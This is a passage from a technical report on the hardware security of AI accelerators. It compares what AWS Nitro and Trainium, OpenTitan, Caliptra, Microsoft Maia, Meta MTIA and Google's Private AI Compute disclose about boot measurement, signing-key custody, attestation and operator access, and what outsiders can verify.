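It also limits what a boot measurement can establish. A server that started with one version of the hypervisor in January may be running another in March without having restarted. The January measurements would then be an accurate record of software that is no longer running.

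AWS engineers write the firmware for the cards, and updates arrive as signed packages, so whoever holds the signing key authorises an update. AWS does not say who holds this key, where it is kept, or how many people must approve its use. Google, by contrast, has described how it protects the key for Titan's firmware.

AWS describes no step at which customers approve a new hypervisor or learn which version is running. Under its *Service Terms*, AWS may apply upgrades and patches, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance.

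### The claim that no employee has access

In *No AWS operator access*, another chapter of the white paper, AWS says zero operator access means that no person or system can log in to the host, read an instance's memory, or read customer data on encrypted disks. *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* (AWS, 2024) extends the claim to accelerators, including Trainium. It says that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU.

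Suppose an AWS engineer wants to copy the model weights on a customer's Trainium2 server. The engineer has no shell to log in to. Staff can maintain the server with administrative commands, but every command requires authorisation and is logged, and none returns customer data. If the engineer changes the Controller's early firmware, the TPM should keep the drive locked at the next start. If the engineer tries to rewrite the main board's firmware from the processor, the Security Chip should block the attempt.

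The update system could still be used to defeat the other protections. The hypervisor controls access to the memory of every VM on the server, and installing a version that copied memory would require only a valid signature and a command. AWS as a company clearly could obtain both. An engineer acting alone presumably couldn't, but AWS has not published the procedure that would prevent it. The statement that there is "no mechanism" therefore describes the software AWS has chosen to deploy, and the next signed update could make it false.

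AWS has strengthened one part of the claim with a mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component inside the hypervisor that has sole access to VMs' memory, processor state and devices, so the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. AWS proved that this component prevents anyone unauthorised from reading or changing a VM's private data. The proof, which Wilson puts at 330,000 lines, currently covers the operations that start, run and shut down a VM, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct.

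The proof is strong evidence that the code meets its specification, but it cannot show that a particular server is running that code. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source and the proofs, which would at least let them check that the specification is sensible. For now AWS offers the engine on instances with Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor, and Saidi does not mention Trainium. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) refers to covering more functions, including the management of PCI devices, which accelerators usually are. That work could matter a good deal for Trainium, because an accelerator holds a copy of whatever the VM sends it.

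Wilson lists four layers that enforce the ban on access: hardware, software, contract and audit. An outsider with enough access could in principle check the physical separation of the cards and the absence of a shell. The contract and the logs depend much more on Amazon. The control plane collects the logs, and AWS does not describe giving them to customers. Physical security also depends on procedure. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, biometric checks and routine audits of who entered a data centre, and says that disks that have held customer data stay under AWS's control until staff have securely decommissioned them.

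In section 96 of its Service Terms, AWS promises that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro instances and no technical means to obtain it. AWS added the clause after NCC Group had reviewed Nitro's design. The clause applies to every customer and gives Amazon a legal reason to keep the claim true. However, a customer could enforce it only after discovering a breach, and Amazon would hold most of the evidence.

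The wording leaves some uncertainty about Trainium. Section 96 covers instances and their attached encrypted disks but does not mention accelerators. A Trainium chip is part of the instance a customer rents, so the natural reading includes it. The clause also refers to "AWS personnel", whereas the 2024 claim was about any Amazon employee. This may be only a drafting choice, but *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon moved Annapurna Labs, which designs both Nitro's hardware and Trainium, into a separate organisation outside AWS in December 2025. It is unclear from Section 96 whether Annapurna's engineers count as AWS personnel.

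The terms are weaker for new products. Under them, customers should not use previews to process sensitive data unless AWS tells them otherwise. Dotson reports that Trainium3SR is in limited preview, so a customer with valuable model weights would need AWS to confirm that this warning doesn't apply.

Many people use Trainium without renting an instance, by sending prompts to models on Bedrock, AWS's hosted model service. Nitro protects an instance from the people who operate the host, but AWS also controls the account in which Bedrock's models run, so Nitro alone would not keep AWS staff from reaching customers' data. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes an inference engine for Bedrock designed to give operators no technical means of reaching that data. If it works as described, the engine closes this gap.

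### What Nitro does for Trainium

In a server with Trainium chips, Nitro verifies the host's firmware before the processor starts, assigns the accelerator to a customer's VM, and controls the host's route to the network. The Nitro Controller also manages the firmware of every other component in the server, which should include Trainium. But *The components of the Nitro System* mentions Trainium only as another product from Annapurna and doesn't describe how the chip starts.

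In April 2024 AWS set out three principles for secure AI hardware: the operator must have no access to customers' data, customers must be able to block their own staff and software from it too, and every externally accessible link between accelerators must be encrypted. AWS said Nitro already met the first. For the second it pointed to Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas that a customer can create inside an instance, but these worked only on the main processor. AWS planned to extend the protection to Trainium2. A customer could then encrypt a model with its own key, and only approved software would receive the key and load the model into the accelerator.

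AWS has since delivered at least part of this. AWS (2025) announced in September 2025 that customers could check the software on their instances, including those with AI chips, through NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that AWS provides to each VM. The check compares the instance with measurements of the customer's own machine image, which contains the operating system and programs the customer chose. A customer can have a decryption key released only if the instance passes. AWS does not say that the check covers the firmware inside Trainium, and the announcement does not mention the 2024 plan.

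Support also varies by generation. A July 2026 copy of AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists both types of Trainium2 instance but neither first-generation Trainium nor Trainium3. AWS may have been slow to add Trainium3, but that is somewhat less likely because the list had gained GPU instances since an April copy. If the list is accurate, a customer who moves a model from Trainium2 to Trainium3 can no longer make this check.

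AWS's technical pages on Trainium3, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* and *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, describe the chip's arithmetic, memory and connections but don't mention secure boot, an identity key, memory encryption or attestation. The chip may well have some of these features, since a company that has spent a decade on Nitro is unlikely to let an accelerator load unverified firmware. But Google's engineers have at least named a root-of-trust controller inside Ironwood, and Amazon has published nothing comparable about Trainium3.

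The links between chips show why this matters. The largest Trainium3 system joins 144 chips in 36 servers, with four chips in each. Data can leave a server through the ordinary network, which Nitro encrypts, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* confirms for Trainium2. It can also travel over NeuronLink, Amazon's direct connection between accelerators. In the 144-chip system, the ordinary network gives each chip about 25 gigabytes per second, and NeuronLink gives it more than 80 times as much. When a model is too large for one server, most of the traffic between its parts is likely to use NeuronLink.

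AWS's own principle calls for encrypting the NeuronLink connections between servers if anyone can reach them from outside. AWS said in 2024 that Trainium2 would offer secure communication between devices, but it doesn't say on its Trainium3 pages whether NeuronLink traffic is encrypted. It also doesn't explain how it checks the firmware on the switches that connect the servers. A customer who wanted evidence about the whole machine would need it for 36 hosts, 144 accelerators and the switches. NitroTPM would supply only part of the evidence about the hosts, even if AWS supported it on them.

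AWS's *Confidential Computing* page says that instance memory is always encrypted on hosts with Graviton2, AMD Milan, Intel Ice Lake or later processors. It does not say this about the memory attached to Trainium (144 gigabytes on each Trainium3), which holds most of a running model's weights. This memory is hard to remove, as it is on a TPU, but AWS has not said whether it relies on that for security.

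AWS is clearer about debugging the host. Its operators cannot debug a production server in place. When a fault is too subtle to diagnose from outside, they work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate Nitro hardware made for debugging. AWS's acceptance of this inconvenience makes its no-access claim more credible. But it also means that Nitro hardware with greater access exists, and AWS does not explain what prevents the debugging hardware's firmware from running on a production server. For Trainium, AWS describes a tool that lets customers trace their own programs down to operations on the chip. It does not say whether Amazon's engineers have deeper debugging functions or who can turn them on.

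The white paper also predates Trainium3 and Nitro v7, the new generation of cards that AWS announced on December 1, 2026. Haranas quotes AWS's chief executive on the new card's bandwidth, which is four times that of its predecessor, and on security in general terms, but not on any change to the boot process. The basic design is probably the same, since AWS still describes Nitro in the same way, but the details may have changed.

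The table below dates each gap in the same way as the table for Google.

| Matter | Nitro servers | Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Order of steps disclosed, and proofs about early firmware reported. Source code: not found in public documents (AWS, February 2024) | Boot stages and code: not found in public documents (AWS, August 2026) |
| Signing-key custody | Signed updates disclosed. Who holds the keys or approves their use: not found in public documents (AWS, February 2024) | Not found in public documents (AWS, August 2026) |
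| Chip generations covered | No-operator-access claim covers all Nitro instances. Boot process of Nitro v7: not found in public documents (Haranas, December 2026) | No-operator-access claim covers all generations on Nitro. NitroTPM support listed for Trainium2; for the first generation and Trainium3: not found in public documents (AWS, July 2026) |
| Memory encryption | Always on for host memory with the processors listed by AWS | Encryption of the chip's own memory: not found in public documents (AWS, June 2026; AWS, August 2026) |
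| Debug access | None in place on production servers. What keeps debugging firmware off them: not found in public documents (AWS, February 2024) | Customers can trace their own programs. Who can unlock any deeper functions: not found in public documents (AWS, August 2026) |
| Reference values | Expected measurements for Nitro and host firmware: not found in public documents (AWS, February 2024) | Customers can calculate values for their own software on Trainium2. Values for Trainium firmware: not found in public documents (AWS, August 2026) |

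## Open-source security designs, and what Microsoft and Meta disclose

Google and Amazon describe how Titan and the Nitro Controller start, but they have apparently not published the code. Anyone can read the source code of OpenTitan and Caliptra, two other root-of-trust projects that Google helped found. OpenTitan is a separate chip, like Titan, whereas manufacturers build Caliptra into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. The source code includes the circuit designs, which engineers write as text in a specialised language. Design software then turns the text into a layout of transistors.

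### OpenTitan

Google, Western Digital, the Swiss university ETH Zürich, the non-profit lowRISC and other partners unveiled OpenTitan in November 2019, according to *OpenTitan, the Open Source Hardware Root-of-Trust, is Shipping Now in Commercial Chromebooks*. lowRISC now maintains it. Outsiders can read the circuit descriptions, the boot code and the tests. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), more than 275 people have contributed code, and over 40,000 tests run every night. The tests cover more than 90% of the code and intended functions of the main design, called Earl Grey. This coverage is thorough, but it shows only that the tests exercised the logic, which could still be wrong in a case nobody tried.

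The design distinguishes the company that makes the chip (the silicon creator) from the company that uses it (the silicon owner). In the boot process that Google documents, the chip's ROM checks the next stage of boot code, and that stage checks the owner's software against the owner's public key. Ownership can pass to a buyer, who can then sign updates without anyone else's countersignature.

At least one OpenTitan chip is on sale. Nuvoton makes it, and Google announced in March 2026 that it was shipping in Chromebooks. Google also expected to start using OpenTitan in its data centres later that year, but public documents don't yet confirm that it has. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos finished a design in October 2025 based on Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for building into larger chips.

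The Titan chips already in Google's servers must have a different design from OpenTitan, because production of OpenTitan chips began only in 2025. The two designs may share some parts, and they are easy to confuse because a Google Cloud document from September 2024 lists OpenTitan as an open-source project used in Titan chips. The OpenTitan code may reveal a good deal about Google's future servers, but it is weak evidence about the older ones.

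### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed Caliptra together and announced it through the Open Compute Project, an organisation in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware (Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*). The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts the specification, circuit descriptions, ROM and firmware. The tests and their coverage reports are also public, according to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a presentation by a Microsoft engineer (Kelly, 2025). In the specification, *Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance asks manufacturers to use the code unmodified, so one careful review can serve many different chips.

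Like Titan, Caliptra derives its attestation keys from a secret in its fuses and a measurement of its firmware, so changed firmware produces different keys. Its ROM also includes the debug state in the key derivation and records it in a certificate, so a chip with debugging switched on cannot pass for a locked one. Every certificate has two signatures, one using a scheme meant to resist quantum computers.

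Several manufacturers have announced products with Caliptra:

- ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED built it into the AST2700, a controller for managing servers remotely. ASPEED Technology (2024) expected mass production in 2025.
- ScaleFlux advertised its FC5116 as the first controller for solid-state drives to include Caliptra (DBTA's *ScaleFlux to Accelerate Innovation with Expanded Storage and Memory Technology*). It planned for customers to begin production in 2025, according to TechPowerUp.
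- Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips.

These announcements mostly describe plans, and none is for an accelerator. Google's documents don't name a TPU generation that contains Caliptra, and Kelly says it is part of Microsoft's server design but doesn't name a chip. The specification is therefore good evidence of what a TPU or a Microsoft accelerator could do, but not of what any particular one does.

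### Two signatures, and sometimes one signer

Caliptra's firmware needs a signature from the vendor, which makes the chip, and another from the owner, which operates it. According to CHIPS Alliance, the vendor signs to vouch that the firmware is genuine, and the owner signs to ensure that the chip accepts only updates the owner has authorised.

If AMD sells a cloud company a processor that contains Caliptra, both companies must sign any new Caliptra firmware before it can run on the cloud company's machines, whichever company wrote it. A thief who stole AMD's key would still need the cloud company's signature.

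This works better if the cloud has a hash of its public key burned into the chip's fuses, which is optional. Caliptra will then load only firmware that the cloud has signed. Without that hash, Caliptra takes the chip owner's public key from the firmware file. An attacker could add a signature made with their own key to firmware that AMD has signed, and the chip would start. The attestation would include a hash of the attacker's key, but a verifier would notice only if it knew which hash to expect.

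The vendor also issues the certificate for the chip's first identity key. A dishonest worker might copy a chip's secret in the factory, so the specification lets the owner burn up to two random 16-byte values into the fuses after delivery. The chip then derives a second identity from the factory secret and the new values, so someone who has only the factory secret cannot reproduce it. The owner still relies partly on the vendor's certificate when first registering the new identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October talk by Google and AMD engineers on extending this kind of control by letting data-centre operators and their tenants add their own identity certificates to hardware.

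If a TPU contains Caliptra and runs in Google's own data centre, Google is both vendor and owner. The chip still requires two signatures, and its attestation still includes hashes of two keys, but Google controls both keys, so nobody outside Google has to approve the firmware. A customer cannot tell from the hashes whether the keys belong to one company or two. Having separate teams hold the keys would still hinder a rogue employee, and the random values still protect against a dishonest contractor at the packaging plant.

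Google now sells TPUs for customers' own sites, so a buyer could in principle hold the owner's key and block updates it did not want. However, the buyer would struggle to judge what an update did if Google kept the source code secret.

### Whether open designs remove the need to trust the company

The Azure Integrated HSM (hardware security module) is a Microsoft chip that stores encryption keys and uses them without releasing them to the server's memory. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* says the chip's attestation makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual" and lets customers and regulators confirm that the approved hardware, firmware and configuration are in place. Microsoft has published the chip's firmware and a report by outside auditors.

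To check an AI chip against its published source, an outsider would have to connect that source to the circuits that process a customer's data. Manufacturing is the hardest part to follow. Design software turns the source into a layout, and a foundry turns the layout into silicon. The Caliptra specification leaves physical integration and factory security to the vendor. A company could add a few hundred gates that leak a key, and the chip would still behave normally in a customer's tests. Attestation wouldn't expose the change, because the vendor certifies the identity key and could certify an altered chip too. The specification discusses attackers who might trick a vendor into certifying a false Caliptra, and notes that vendors have incentives to prevent this. Relying on those incentives is reasonable against an outside attacker, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts the vendor. The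 remaining option is to cut open sample chips and compare them with the design.

Checking which firmware a chip has loaded is easier. Caliptra measures its own firmware, so an outsider can compile the public source and compare hashes. For this to work, the company must share the attestation, and the build must produce exactly the same bytes every time. This check does not work for the ROM, because the ROM takes the measurement. An altered ROM could report the hash of the published firmware while running something else.

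Even if Caliptra had no flaws, it would be only a very small part of an accelerator. Kelly puts its size at about 1.64 million logic gates and 585 kilobytes of memory, or roughly 35 million transistors at four per gate and six per bit of memory. Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator has more than 140 billion transistors, so if it contained Caliptra, the public design would describe about one in 4,000 of them. A root of trust should be small because that makes it easier to check, but the model weights and users' prompts pass through the rest of the chip.

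Caliptra's ability to verify the rest of the chip depends on how the manufacturer connects it. In the simpler arrangement, passive mode, the accelerator's own boot ROM measures the accelerator's firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which later signs it. Caliptra will sign a false measurement if the boot ROM sends one. The specification lists this attack in its table of threats but leaves the mitigation blank. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the signatures on the accelerator's firmware before the firmware can run, which protects much better against an outside attacker. However, the firmware can still be secret, in which case people outside the company learn only that the company approved a file with a certain hash.

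Publishing a design also doesn't change who holds the signing keys. Google Cloud says it follows Kerckhoffs' principle, under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. That principle concerns attackers who don't have the key, whereas the company has it and can sign another version of the firmware that it never publishes.

Microsoft's claim is therefore too strong. It fits the HSM's firmware fairly well, since outsiders can read the code and may be able to match it to an attestation. But it fits the hardware poorly, because the planned release covers the firmware, driver and software, and Microsoft promises only a working group for the hardware. A regulator would still have to trust Microsoft's description of the chip.

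Defenders of open designs can reply that outsiders find flaws in designs they can read, and that most customers have more to fear from an honest mistake than from a backdoor. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC exposed the silicon of OpenTitan chips by etching and milling, then attacked them with lasers and tried to infer secret keys from physical signals such as power use (Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*). Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures for later chips. Google and lowRISC took part, so the evaluation was not fully independent. But the test tools are public, and a sceptical laboratory could buy a Chromebook with an OpenTitan chip and repeat the experiments without asking Google, which it could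 not do with a Titan chip that never leaves Google's data centres.

Caliptra has had similar scrutiny. NCC Group (2023) reviewed it for Microsoft, and one goal was to ensure that nobody could silently drop a measurement from the record. A backdoor in the source code would also have to escape the notice of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which share the code but compete with one another.

Openness also makes a secret change harder to explain. A company with closed firmware can call an unfamiliar hash in an attestation a routine update, but a company with open firmware has to explain why the hash matches no published version. It might say that it is delaying publication of an urgent security fix until every machine has it, which would be believable for a few weeks but not for a year. This constrains a company that wants to keep its reputation, provided that customers receive the attestations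 and somebody compares them.

### Microsoft's security modules and Maia

Microsoft has built several security chips for its servers. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024) describes an earlier one, Project Cerberus, as a root of trust that ensures a secure boot. Microsoft's more recent design includes a control module with a management controller, Hydra. According to Microsoft, a root of trust inside Hydra checks and measures the controller's firmware. Another component, Azure Boost, takes over networking and storage from the main processor, much as Amazon's Nitro Cards do. Kelly says Microsoft put the Integrated HSM (hardware security module) in all new Azure servers in 2025.

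These modules protect the server around an accelerator. Microsoft has published much less about its own accelerators, the Maia series. Microsoft uses these chips to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Many people who depend on Maia therefore never rent the chip, and would need Microsoft to pass on any evidence about the hardware.

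In *Inside Maia 100*, a Hot Chips conference presentation, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) include a diagram of the first-generation chip, Maia 100, with a block labelled "Security Management", but they don't explain what it does. They do say that the network between chips has a built-in encryption engine to help protect users' data.

Microsoft's *Maia 200* (January 2026), on the second-generation chip, covers security in one sentence, stating that integration with Azure's control plane provides security, diagnostics and management for each chip and rack. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) adds that the control plane distributes firmware across the fleet without interrupting service. This long article mentions no root of trust, secure boot or attestation. It also doesn't say whether the chip keeps Maia 100's network encryption, although the new network can join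 6,144 chips. ServeTheHome's detailed report on a later talk, *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), doesn't mention security either. Microsoft may well have built all these features, but the public evidence doesn't show who signs Maia 200's firmware or whether the chip can prove what it has loaded.

The Integrated HSM would not fill this gap. If Microsoft puts one in each Maia server, as its statement about new servers implies, the HSM can protect the key to an encrypted model. But the weights are outside the HSM once the server has decrypted them and loaded them into the accelerator's 216 gigabytes of memory.

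These questions will soon matter more because Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference system for its own products, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports. Microsoft announced Maia 300 on October 12, 2026 (Borkar and Dighe, 2026, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*). The chip sends a model's working memory of a conversation to other chips over an Ethernet network. Anyone who could read that traffic might recover parts of what a user wrote, so encrypting it would be valuable.

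### Meta's MTIA

Meta (2026) describes the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, or MTIA, as a family of in-house chips that it developed with Broadcom. Converge Digest's *Meta Expands MTIA Custom AI Chip Roadmap* lists racks that connect up to 72 of the chips, the software that runs on them, and servers that follow Open Compute Project designs. The servers' use of these designs does not show that MTIA contains Caliptra, because the project publishes designs for many kinds of equipment and a company can adopt its racks without its root of trust.

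It is not publicly clear how an MTIA chip starts, who holds its firmware signing key, or whether it can produce an attestation. Meta uses the chips for its own services, such as recommendations and AI assistants, so it has less commercial reason than Google or Amazon to answer these questions for tenants. A regulator who wanted to know what an MTIA chip was running would have to ask Meta.

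## What an outsider can check in an attestation

Amazon and Google both use attestation on machines that run AI models, but they share very different parts of it with outsiders. An Amazon customer can obtain a signed document and check it with ordinary software. Google's Private AI Compute gives users no such document. Google checks its own servers, and a user's phone can verify only that the server can use a particular key.

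### Amazon's two attestation documents

Amazon's older attestation document comes from a Nitro Enclave, a small VM with no disk, network connection or login. The enclave exchanges data only with the instance around it. The customer builds an image file containing the enclave's kernel and program, and the build tool prints the hashes the image should produce at startup. The customer therefore has the reference values before the enclave runs. When the enclave starts, the Nitro Hypervisor measures the image. On request, it signs a document in which register PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the kernel and PCR2 the customer's program. If the customer turns on debugging, these registers contain zeros, so a verifier can reject the enclave.

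A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root certificate that Amazon publishes, so anyone can verify an attestation. For example, an open-source library from 0xsequence lets the client of a web service check each reply. The library follows the certificates to the root, compares the root's hash with the one Amazon publishes, and confirms that the attestation contains the client's random number. The attestation must also contain a hash of the request and the reply, so nobody can attach a genuine attestation to a different reply.

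Because enclaves cannot use Trainium, a customer who wants evidence about an instance with Trainium2 chips uses NitroTPM. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the procedure. The customer builds an "attestable" machine image, calculates its reference values and starts an instance from it. A program inside the instance then requests a document, which NitroTPM generates and the Nitro Hypervisor signs.

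AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists every field in the attestation document. The document contains the time, the register values, the certificates and an identifier for the part of the hypervisor that issued it. Three optional fields can hold a random number from the verifier, a public key, and up to 1,024 bytes of other data the customer chooses. The certificates lead to a root still named "aws.nitro-enclaves", so a verifier has to check which kind of document it has received. PCR0 covers the customer's image in an enclave's document but AWS's code in a NitroTPM document.

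According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, three registers show whether an instance started from the right image:

- PCR4 covers the boot file. In an attestable image this file contains hashes of the software it will load later, and it refuses anything that doesn't match. One hash can therefore stand for all the code the instance will run.
- PCR12 covers the command line, the text options that the kernel receives when it starts. A customer who checks PCR4 should check this too, because an option can make an unaltered Linux kernel open a shell instead of starting its usual programs.
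- PCR7 covers the rules for secure boot, including which certificate must have signed the boot file. A customer can check PCR7 instead of PCR4 and keep the same reference value when the image changes.

Old signed images with known flaws still pass a PCR7 check, which is the usual weakness of secure boot. To exclude such an image, the customer has to create a new certificate, build new images with it and change the reference value.

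The customer can leave the checking to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys. The owner of a model encrypts the weights and writes the reference values into the policy for the decryption key. An instance sends its attestation document to KMS with its decryption request. KMS checks the document against the policy and encrypts its response with the public key in the document. Someone who intercepts the response cannot read it without the matching private key, which should exist only inside the instance.

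The public key should be in the signed part of the document. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells encrypted access to AI models. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code, including Miller's, had missed the problem.

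A customer who prefers not to use KMS can validate the document elsewhere or ask an independent verifier to do it. AWS wrote its validation guide for this purpose. A verifier following the guide must switch off the check for revoked certificates and rely on expiry dates, and the root certificate lasts 30 years. If a thief copied one of Amazon's signing keys and Amazon revoked the certificate, the verifier would not learn of the revocation through this procedure.

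AWS says that attestation can prove "to any party" that an instance is running only trusted software. Any party can check the signature on the attestation document, but a hospital that wanted to send patient records to a model company's instance would also need to know what the image contained. Ideally, the hospital would build the image itself from source and compare the result with PCR4. AWS leaves the contents of the image to its customer, in this case the model company. If the company had included a program that copied the records, the document would still identify the image correctly but would not reveal that program.

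### An update that leaves the registers unchanged

PCR0 and PCR1 generally measure the first code to run in the instance, and AWS controls that code. AWS says these two registers always hold constant values in a NitroTPM document so that it can update the code safely. A customer therefore cannot use them to tell whether the code has changed.

Take one instance that starts three times. F₁ and F₂ are two versions of AWS's early boot code, and X and Y are two versions of the customer's boot file. Leaving out some smaller entries that real firmware adds, the register for the customer's file at the first start is

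PCR4 = H(0 ‖ H(X))

On a standard TPM, the register for the early code would work in the same way, with PCR0 = H(0 ‖ H(F₁)). In the NitroTPM document, PCR0 is a constant, c. The customer keeps a model's decryption key in KMS, and the key's policy lists the expected values of PCR4 and PCR12. The PCR4 values in the table are invented, and the command line stays the same throughout.

| Start | AWS's early code | Customer's boot file | PCR0 | PCR4 | Decision by KMS |
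|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | F₁ | X | c | 5e90… | Releases the key |
| After the customer changes its image | F₁ | Y | c | c41b… | Refuses |
| After AWS changes its early code | F₂ | X | c | 5e90… | Releases the key |

The customer's change is visible immediately, and KMS will not release the key until the customer updates the policy. The first and third starts give the same values, so AWS's change is not visible. On a standard TPM, it would have changed PCR0 from H(0 ‖ H(F₁)) to H(0 ‖ H(F₂)).

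AWS has a sensible reason for this. If PCR0 changed with every update, a customer who had put it in a key policy would lose access to the key whenever AWS fixed a bug, perhaps on thousands of instances at once. The drawback is that the customer has to trust the early code without a measurement of it. In a standard TPM boot, the early code also hashes the next file and sends the result to the TPM. If NitroTPM works this way, an F₂ with a backdoor could start Y and report the hash of X.

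A customer who distrusts AWS altogether loses little from the constant values, because the Nitro Hypervisor signs the document and no register contains a measurement of the hypervisor. An altered hypervisor could therefore sign any values. A PCR0 that changed would help with smaller failures. If researchers found a flaw in F₁, the customer could require F₂ before releasing a key. If a rogue employee installed an unknown version on one server, the customer would have some chance of noticing.

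The registers also don't cover the Nitro Cards, the Security Chip or the firmware inside Trainium. On a Trainium2 instance, PCR4 covers the driver that sends work to the accelerator, because the driver is part of the customer's image. How the chip handles that work depends on its firmware, which the document doesn't cover.

The document may still be useful to a regulator, because the software it describes often doesn't belong to the cloud company that signs it. If Anthropic started an attestable image on a Trainium2 instance, Anthropic's software would determine PCR4 and Amazon would sign that value. A regulator who doubted Anthropic but trusted Amazon could confirm that the instance had started that image, and Anthropic could not forge the evidence. The regulator would still need Anthropic to provide the document and explain the image. When Amazon runs its own models on its own chips, it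 signs evidence about its own software, so the regulator has no independent signer to trust.

### The chain behind Google's Private AI Compute

When a phone sends private data to Private AI Compute for a Gemini model to process, the request goes first to a frontend server, then to a server that chooses a TPU machine, and then to that machine. The answer returns through another group of servers, which check it against Google's content policies. All the servers except the TPU machines run in TEEs on AMD processors.

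NCC Group's 2025 review for Google explains how these machines establish trust in one another. The links are as follows:

1. **Phone to frontend server.** Google builds a public key into the phone's software or settings. The phone encrypts its data so that only a server with the use of the matching private key can read it. The phone holds no reference value, and it verifies possession of the key, not a measurement.
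2. **Frontend server to Keystore.** Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the private key and uses it on the server's behalf. Before decrypting anything, it verifies that the server has an authorisation token with a valid signature from Borg Prime.
3. **Frontend server to Borg Prime.** Borg Prime is the system that coordinates all the tasks on Google's network. The server's AMD processor signs an attestation report, and Borg Prime is the verifier. Google holds the reference values internally. If the report passes, Borg Prime signs the token.
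4. **Server to server.** Every other server in a TEE generates its own key pair when it starts. Borg Prime verifies the server's attestation and signs a token for the public key, and the servers verify one another's tokens before they exchange data.
5. **TPU machine.** The evidence here depends on factory keys bound to Titan. Google endorses those keys, holds the reference values and verifies the result before giving the machine a working credential.

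The tokens expire, but a server whose clock is wrong might accept an expired one, so Google runs a protected time service for its machines. The servers also need a way to identify the key Borg Prime signs with. They use root public keys, which an internal certificate authority distributes when Google sets up the servers.

AMD is the only other company whose signature appears in the chain, and Google checks that signature on the user's behalf. In RFC 9334's terms, Borg Prime's token resembles a passport, but another Google system, Keystore, inspects it. *Private AI Compute*, Google's post introducing the service, says that the service uses remote attestation and encryption to connect to the user. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the phone checks the attestation.

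If Google altered the frontend server to copy users' messages, and Borg Prime issued a token to the altered version, Keystore would keep decrypting. The phone would find the same key at the other end and send its data as usual. This is the main reason NCC Group concluded that the system cannot protect users from Google as a whole.

Google (2023) describes a design for Project Oak, its open-source work on TEEs, that gives the user's device more to check. The client receives an attestation report and a signed endorsement of the server's software. It verifies the endorsement, checks a proof that the endorsement appears in a transparency log, and confirms that the report and the endorsement refer to the same software. These checks show that the client has reached the same published version as everybody else. Private AI Compute uses Oak's protocol for its encrypted connection, but in the 2025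 chain the phone's trust still depended on one key.

Google limits its ability to single out a user. Two outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, run relays that hide the phone's internet address from the service. A Google server also checks that the phone is genuine and signs a token for it without seeing the token's final form. When the phone later presents the finished token to use the service, Google cannot match it to the earlier request. Google therefore couldn't easily choose in advance whose messages would reach a secretly altered server. The messages might still reveal who sent them, and the relays don't stop an altered server from copying everything it receives.

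### The ledger of hashes, and what Google delivered in 2026

Since the service began in November 2025, Google has published hashes of its application software in a ledger, and it says each hash appears there before the software serves any users. A talk listed by Transparency.dev describes the general method. For each program, the developer signs an endorsement, which contains an expiry date and claims that others could in principle prove false. The signature then goes into Rekor, a public transparency log.

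A hash in a ledger commits Google to a particular file. If a former employee or a court later produced the program that had handled users' messages in a certain month, anyone could compute its hash and look for it in the ledger. If the hash were missing, Google would have to explain why. The possibility of such a check is a deterrent, but the check works only after the fact and only if somebody obtains the file.

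On an ordinary day, the ledger is much less useful to an outsider. A list of hashes doesn't show what the programs do or which of them a given server is running. To find out what a server is running, a user would need its attestation, which stays inside Google. NCC Group noted in 2025 that only Google, or auditors Google had given internal access, could check whether someone had compromised the system's software. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to recognise a genuine endorsement key, so an auditor following them might have accepted a false one. The ledger covers application software, and Google doesn't say that it includes the TPUs' firmware.

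Google promised in its 2025 white paper to let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. It also promised further outside audits, more support for inspecting its code and binaries, and rewards for researchers who found flaws in the service.

By late September 2026, Google had kept some of these promises. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google had published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. The audit fulfils the promise of further audits, and the public record continues the work on the ledger. Google also invited privacy specialists to review the architecture and the methods of verification, but Pogorelec does not mention a reward programme, which would go further than an invitation.

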